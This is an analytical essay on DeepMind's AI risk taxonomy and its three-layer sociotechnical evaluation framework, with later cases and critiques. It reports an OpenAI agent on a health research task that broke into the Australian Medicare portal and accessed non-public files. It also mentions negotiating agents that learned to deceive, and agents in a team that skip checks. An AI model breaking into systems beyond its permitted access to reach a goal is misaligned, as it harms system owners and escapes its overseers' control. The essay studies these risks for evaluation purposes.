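In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to two real influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles.

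Both cases fit the forecast that language models would make disinformation cheaper. They fit less well with the paper's concern that floods of synthetic text could create a false majority opinion. The Iranian operators did generate batches of social media comments, but these attracted few likes or replies. Much of the Russian centre's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some experts had predicted before 2021 that hiring people would remain the cheaper way to produce disinformation, and here the operators used both people and AI. OpenAI found that the campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Two campaigns that one company caught on its own service are a small sample, and the most successful campaigns may not have been found.

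The forecasts about human-like systems have also come partly true. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues mentioned companionship as one of several possible future uses. Gallup has since surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI friend. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of them AI has not replaced human friends.

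Evidence on overreliance is more direct, though it depends on self-reports. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a US survey from May 2026 in which 39% of language model users felt they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers and 22% had felt manipulated, though some may have reported both. These answers match the two interaction risks that the 2021 report labelled "anticipated". The report has much less on emotional attachment. It mentions users' disappointment with a system that does not suit their needs, and compares chatbots with video recommendations that lead to excessive use.

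### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in June 2026 is harder to place on the list. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks with software tools, broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported that the agent was working on a health research task, so whoever set the task apparently did not intend a break-in. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, a delay that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

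Several of the 21 risks come close to describing what this agent did, but none covers a system that takes a harmful action itself in pursuit of a harmless goal. The list includes help with cyberattacks, but under malicious uses, which it defines by a human's intention to cause harm. Its information hazards concern what a model learned in training or can infer from it, whereas this agent obtained files from somebody else's computer. Under misinformation, a model may encourage an illegal act, but a person has to carry it out. In most of the 21 risks, the model produces text that a person or an institution then uses.

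The 2021 report contains a hint of the problem. It describes a 2017 experiment in which two software agents learned to negotiate in English, and learned to deceive each other although nobody had designed them to deceive. Weidinger and colleagues used this as evidence that a chatbot might manipulate its users. The same reasoning applies to a break-in, since a system trained to reach a goal may find a method its designers did not intend. Safety researchers had studied this possibility for years, and two of them helped write the report.

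The gap is therefore mostly due to the decision to leave out capabilities that seemed several years away. That was reasonable for a report on 2021 models, which could write short pieces of code but needed a person to run and correct them. The omission would be serious if a company used the list as a complete checklist for today's agents.

### A list without a ranking

A more general criticism is that the taxonomy names harms but does not rank them by likelihood or severity. For example, an assistant with a stereotyped female persona and a model that writes code for weapons each get one entry. A company with a limited safety budget cannot tell from the list which risks to work on first, and it could claim to have covered most of them even if it neglected the most serious ones.

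Isaac and his co-authors offered the taxonomy as groundwork for measurement and mitigation. They pointed out that tests existed for only some of the risks, and that deciding when a model is safe enough is partly a political question in which a wide range of people should have a say. These were good reasons not to rank the risks precisely in 2021, when any number for the likelihood of most anticipated risks would have been a guess. But they could have offered a rough judgement of severity, which does not need a test. The 2022 version also has an implicit order, because it gives more space to observed risks and discusses their remedies more. That order favours harms that are easy to document over those that might be worse.

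Later events matched items on the list, but this does not show that the list changed what any company did. Its clearest documented use was at DeepMind itself. In 2022, a team that included several of the list's authors trained Sparrow, a research chatbot, to follow a set of rules. The team used the harms in the 2021 report as a starting point for the rules, which included some against claiming a human identity, to address the interaction harms. Sparrow was an experiment, so this is evidence that the list influenced research, not a decision to release or withhold a product. Other researchers later used the 2022 taxonomy as the initial framework for a database that combines dozens of AI risk lists. In 2023, Isaac and several of his coauthors addressed the problem of measurement with a framework for evaluating AI systems at three layers.

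## Evaluating AI systems in use and in society

The 2021 taxonomy named harms but gave no way to measure them. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework for finding out whether a particular system causes such harms. The framework covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video, and uses six broad risk areas similar to those of 2021. All 13 authors worked at DeepMind, and Isaac is listed last.

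Evaluators usually start with a broad target, such as bias. They turn it into something they can observe, measure it and judge whether the result is good enough. Any of these steps can go wrong. One test of harmful stereotypes counted associations between pairs of words, but some pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were harmless. The final judgement also depends on values, so Weidinger and colleagues wanted expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation with affected people to set the thresholds.

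### Context and the three layers

The framework grew out of system safety, a branch of safety engineering associated with Nancy Leveson. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to check each part of a process for ways it could fail, and assumed that these checks together covered the whole process. This works when the parts interact in only a few ways, but it works badly when people and software interact freely, because an accident can then happen even though every part runs as designed, as the algorithm did in the Oakland simulation.

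The framework's main claim is that context determines whether a capability causes harm. A model that invents plausible news stories may be useful to a novelist and dangerous in a news app, but a test of the model alone gives the same result for both. Weidinger and colleagues therefore proposed three layers of evaluation, each adding more context than the last.

| Layer | What evaluators study | Typical methods | Who is best placed to do it |
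|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model or its components, such as filters and training data, produce | Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks), human ratings of outputs, adversarial testing | Model developers |
| Human interaction | What happens to people when they use the system | Behavioural experiments, user studies, monitoring of real use | Application developers |
| Systemic impact | Effects on institutions, the economy, the environment or society at large | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments, civic groups and other outside parties |

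Evaluators can work on all of the layers at once. An economist, for example, can forecast a model's effect on jobs before the model exists. The roles also overlap, since the same company often builds a model and sells an application that uses it. Weidinger and colleagues wanted independent evaluators to test capabilities too, and to keep some of those tests secret. Developers who see a test tend to improve their systems on just that test, until a good score is no longer reliable evidence of capability (Goodhart's law).

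This division of work has a practical weakness. Outsiders are mainly responsible for evaluating systemic impact, but according to the framework, the company that runs a system has the best records of how people use it. Unless a law or an agreement gives outsiders access to those records, they will have to rely on surveys and public statistics.

### Misinformation at each layer

Misinformation is the paper's most detailed example. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a system states falsehoods. Some benchmarks check its statements against Wikipedia, and another, TruthfulQA, tests how often a model repeats false answers learned from human writing. These scores go out of date as knowledge changes. They are also an imperfect guide to harm, since few people will believe a video of a cat scuba diving, but a real photograph with a false caption can mislead many.

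Evaluation at the human-interaction layer examines whether users come to believe the falsehoods. Researchers can show people a system's outputs and test whether they recognise the false ones, or measure whether their opinions change.

Two products that use the same model can mislead their users at different rates. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the model gives a false answer 5% of the time. The first product links to its sources, which helps users catch errors, so they believe only one false answer in five. The second is a voice assistant without links, and its users believe four in five. The first product then creates a false belief in 1% of its answers and the second in 4%, although the model would get the same score on any benchmark of factual accuracy.

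In systemic-impact evaluation, researchers examine whether public knowledge or trust suffers. They can track trust in the news over several years, or estimate how much false synthetic content is circulating. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. If people ask a chatbot instead of posting on the site, they stop adding to a public store of answers, even if all the chatbot's answers are correct.

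A system could pass at the first two layers and still fail at the third. For example, an image generator might label every picture as synthetic and deceive none of its users. But earlier research found that labels on false content can make unlabelled content seem more believable, so one company's labels might make another company's unlabelled fakes more convincing. Once people know that realistic fakes exist, someone caught on camera can also dismiss genuine footage more easily. In 2023 these were plausible concerns about generative AI, and Weidinger and colleagues called for rigorous tests of the effect of labels.

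### What existing tests cover

For the same paper, the authors and their reviewers listed every safety test they knew of by 10 October 2023. They kept those that had been applied to a generative AI system and coded each by risk area, medium and layer. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of the tests were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human-interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic-impact layer.

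A list of this kind may favour the tests that AI developers already know. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a follow-up that Isaac also coauthored. They looked in academic databases and on policy organisations' websites for the names of risks and major models, read the models' documentation, followed citations and invited submissions through a public form. They found more than 200 evaluations published in English between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, most of which still examined the model alone.

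The exact shares are less certain. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 review for figures of less than 6% for human interaction and less than 10% for broader context. These are close to the 2023 shares in reverse order, so somebody may have swapped the labels. Either way, well over 80% of the tests were at the capability layer.

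The gaps by medium were even larger. In the 2023 review, three quarters of the tests covered text. Both reviews found only four tests of audio and none of video, although systems that generated convincing speech and music already existed. Rauh and colleagues pointed out that recordings probably overrepresent some voices and dialects, so a speech generator may work worse for other speakers, but there was no test for this.

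Both reviews found few tests for socioeconomic and environmental harms, or for threats to human autonomy such as manipulation and overreliance. The 2023 review also found few tests for information and safety harms, and the 2024 review found few for malicious use. Even the best-covered area, unfair representation and toxic content, had a narrow focus. Of its 95 tests, 23% measured associations between occupations and two genders, such as whether a model associates nurses with women. Rauh and colleagues traced this focus to two benchmarks that test whether a model can identify which person a pronoun refers to. Developers reused them as general tests of bias, and researchers later applied the same idea to images. Age, disability, religion and social class received much less attention.

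These counts do not measure effort or knowledge gained, since a benchmark that runs in an afternoon and a year-long study of users each count as one evaluation. The reviewers also did not check the quality of the evaluations, and no share for each layer is obviously correct. The empty categories are more informative than the percentages, because a developer who wants to check for one of those harms has no ready-made test.

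Both reviews stop in 2023. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) still complain that many evaluations focus "purely or primarily on the technical or computational aspects", but they offer no new count. They also describe NIST's ARIA evaluation, which took a broader approach by combining model tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and field tests. Their own work prepares for tests with people. Experts in financial services described six uses of AI, including fraud investigation and call centre support, and the team used a language model and human reviewers to turn these into 107 detailed scenarios.

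### Lessons from medicine and car safety

Isaac is also the last author of the 2025 paper on evaluation science, which has coauthors from several universities, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Anthropic. It adds an account, based on the history of other industries, of how evaluation should improve over time and who should pay for it.

In medicine, testing continues after approval. A US database of adverse events helped reveal cases of myocarditis, or heart inflammation, after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues want a similar process for AI, in which problems found after one release lead to better tests before the next release. Monitoring might show, for example, that AI-written code works but users often misunderstand and misapply it. Developers could then test whether code is easy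 to read as well as whether it runs.

The target of a test can change, as it did in car safety. The industry first blamed drivers for accidents and responded with driving lessons and licences. Later, attention turned to how well a car protects the people inside it and, in Europe, also pedestrians and cyclists. The target may also change in tests for a term like "misinformation", which evaluators currently define in many ways.

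This work needs well-funded institutions. In 2022, a single run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford, tested 30 models on capabilities alone. It cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though two companies waived their charges.

The comparison with medicine has limits, which the paper partly acknowledges. A drug has a defined purpose and dose, while people use a language model for thousands of purposes and its developer can change it at any time. The paper therefore suggests starting with high-risk uses, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable users. This is sensible, but the paper is a proposal and reports no new experiment.

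### Testing the claim about context

An AI tutor illustrates the claim about context. A tutor that answers every question correctly will do well on a benchmark, but students may learn from it or just let it do their work.

An experiment could test the claim by giving the same AI tutor to similar classes, with a teacher guiding its use in half of them. If the guided classes learned more, the cause would be how people used the tutor, since the model would be the same. A benchmark of the tutor's answers would not measure what students learned, so it could not replace this experiment.

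Weidinger and colleagues cite two studies of AI in the workplace. One found more creativity among high-skilled employees but more negative emotions among low-skilled ones. In the other, researchers observed a police force and found that a non-generative AI system had amplified unfair discrimination there. Testing only a system's outputs could miss both effects, but two cases are too few to show how often context would change a judgment about safety.

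### The case for capability tests

AI safety researchers have a good reason to concentrate on capabilities, because tests can give a warning before release. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer can discover this in the laboratory and hold the model back. Social effects appear later and are hard to attribute. By the time researchers detect a fall in public trust, millions of people may depend on the system, and politics and social media will have changed as well. Weidinger and colleagues accept much of this. They write that evidence from later impact assessments comes too late to guide development, and mention how hard it was to trace the link between social media and teenage eating disorders.

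A different argument is that a system with misaligned goals, meaning goals its designers did not intend, may cause harm in a hospital, a bank or a laboratory. If so, evaluators would learn little about the risk in one of these places from a careful study of how people use the system in another, and they would do better to examine the model itself.

The framework has a fairly good answer to the argument about timing. It includes capability tests, which it calls "critical, but insufficient", and some evaluations at the other layers, such as laboratory experiments, small pilots and forecasts, can also happen before release. It applies all three layers to dangerous biological information. Evaluators would ask whether a model can produce the information, how hard it would be for a person to use, and how a resulting hazard might spread. This would give a better estimate of the risk than the first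 question alone. But when the possible harm is catastrophic, a developer can reasonably act on the capability result without waiting for the rest.

The framework accommodates misaligned goals less easily. Its human-interaction layer always requires human participants, whereas an agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal can do harm without misleading any user. Context still matters, because the agent could not have reached the portal without internet access. But restricting access limits the harm without correcting the agent's goals, and the restrictions may fail or the next customer may remove them.

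An agent's surroundings may also include other agents. If each agent in a team leaves it to the others to check the work, the team could make a mistake that none of them would make alone, and testing one agent by itself would not reveal it.

System safety is meant for problems of this kind, but the interacting parts here are all machines, a case the three layers do not clearly cover. Testing the whole team would still not address the worry about misaligned goals, because neglecting a check is different from pursuing the wrong aim.

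The 2023 paper tries to bring AI ethics and AI safety together by arguing that the risks each community studies are converging, including "extreme" ones such as new kinds of cyberattack, and that a single framework can cover both. This is the joint position of its 13 authors. The post Isaac signed with Weidinger mentions privacy leaks, job automation and misinformation, but not catastrophic risk. Neither text gives Isaac's own view of how likely an AI catastrophe is, and his work on present harms is not evidence that he thinks it unlikely.

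### Evaluation teams inside Google

Weidinger and colleagues argued that evaluation matters only if it has consequences. They wanted companies to have well-staffed evaluation teams that are separate from the developers and whose results reach decision-makers in time to affect a release. These aims can conflict because evaluators who work beside the developers see new models early but may also come to share the developers' priorities.

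In 2024 Google moved responsibility teams into DeepMind, closer to the people who build its models. In August 2026, DIGITIMES reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for Google's global affairs organisation in early September (*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026). The team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). DeepMind was already restructuring after model delays and several prominent departures, and Demis Hassabis had stepped down as its chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

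The move brought the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work. DIGITIMES reported that some people inside the company feared the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about the team's access.

The 2023 paper recommended distance from the developers, so the team's separation from them is not a fault by that standard. Its new location creates a different conflict of interest, because a department that deals with governments on the company's behalf benefits from favourable safety results. The team could still do its job if Google gives it early access to unreleased models and is willing to delay a launch because of its findings.
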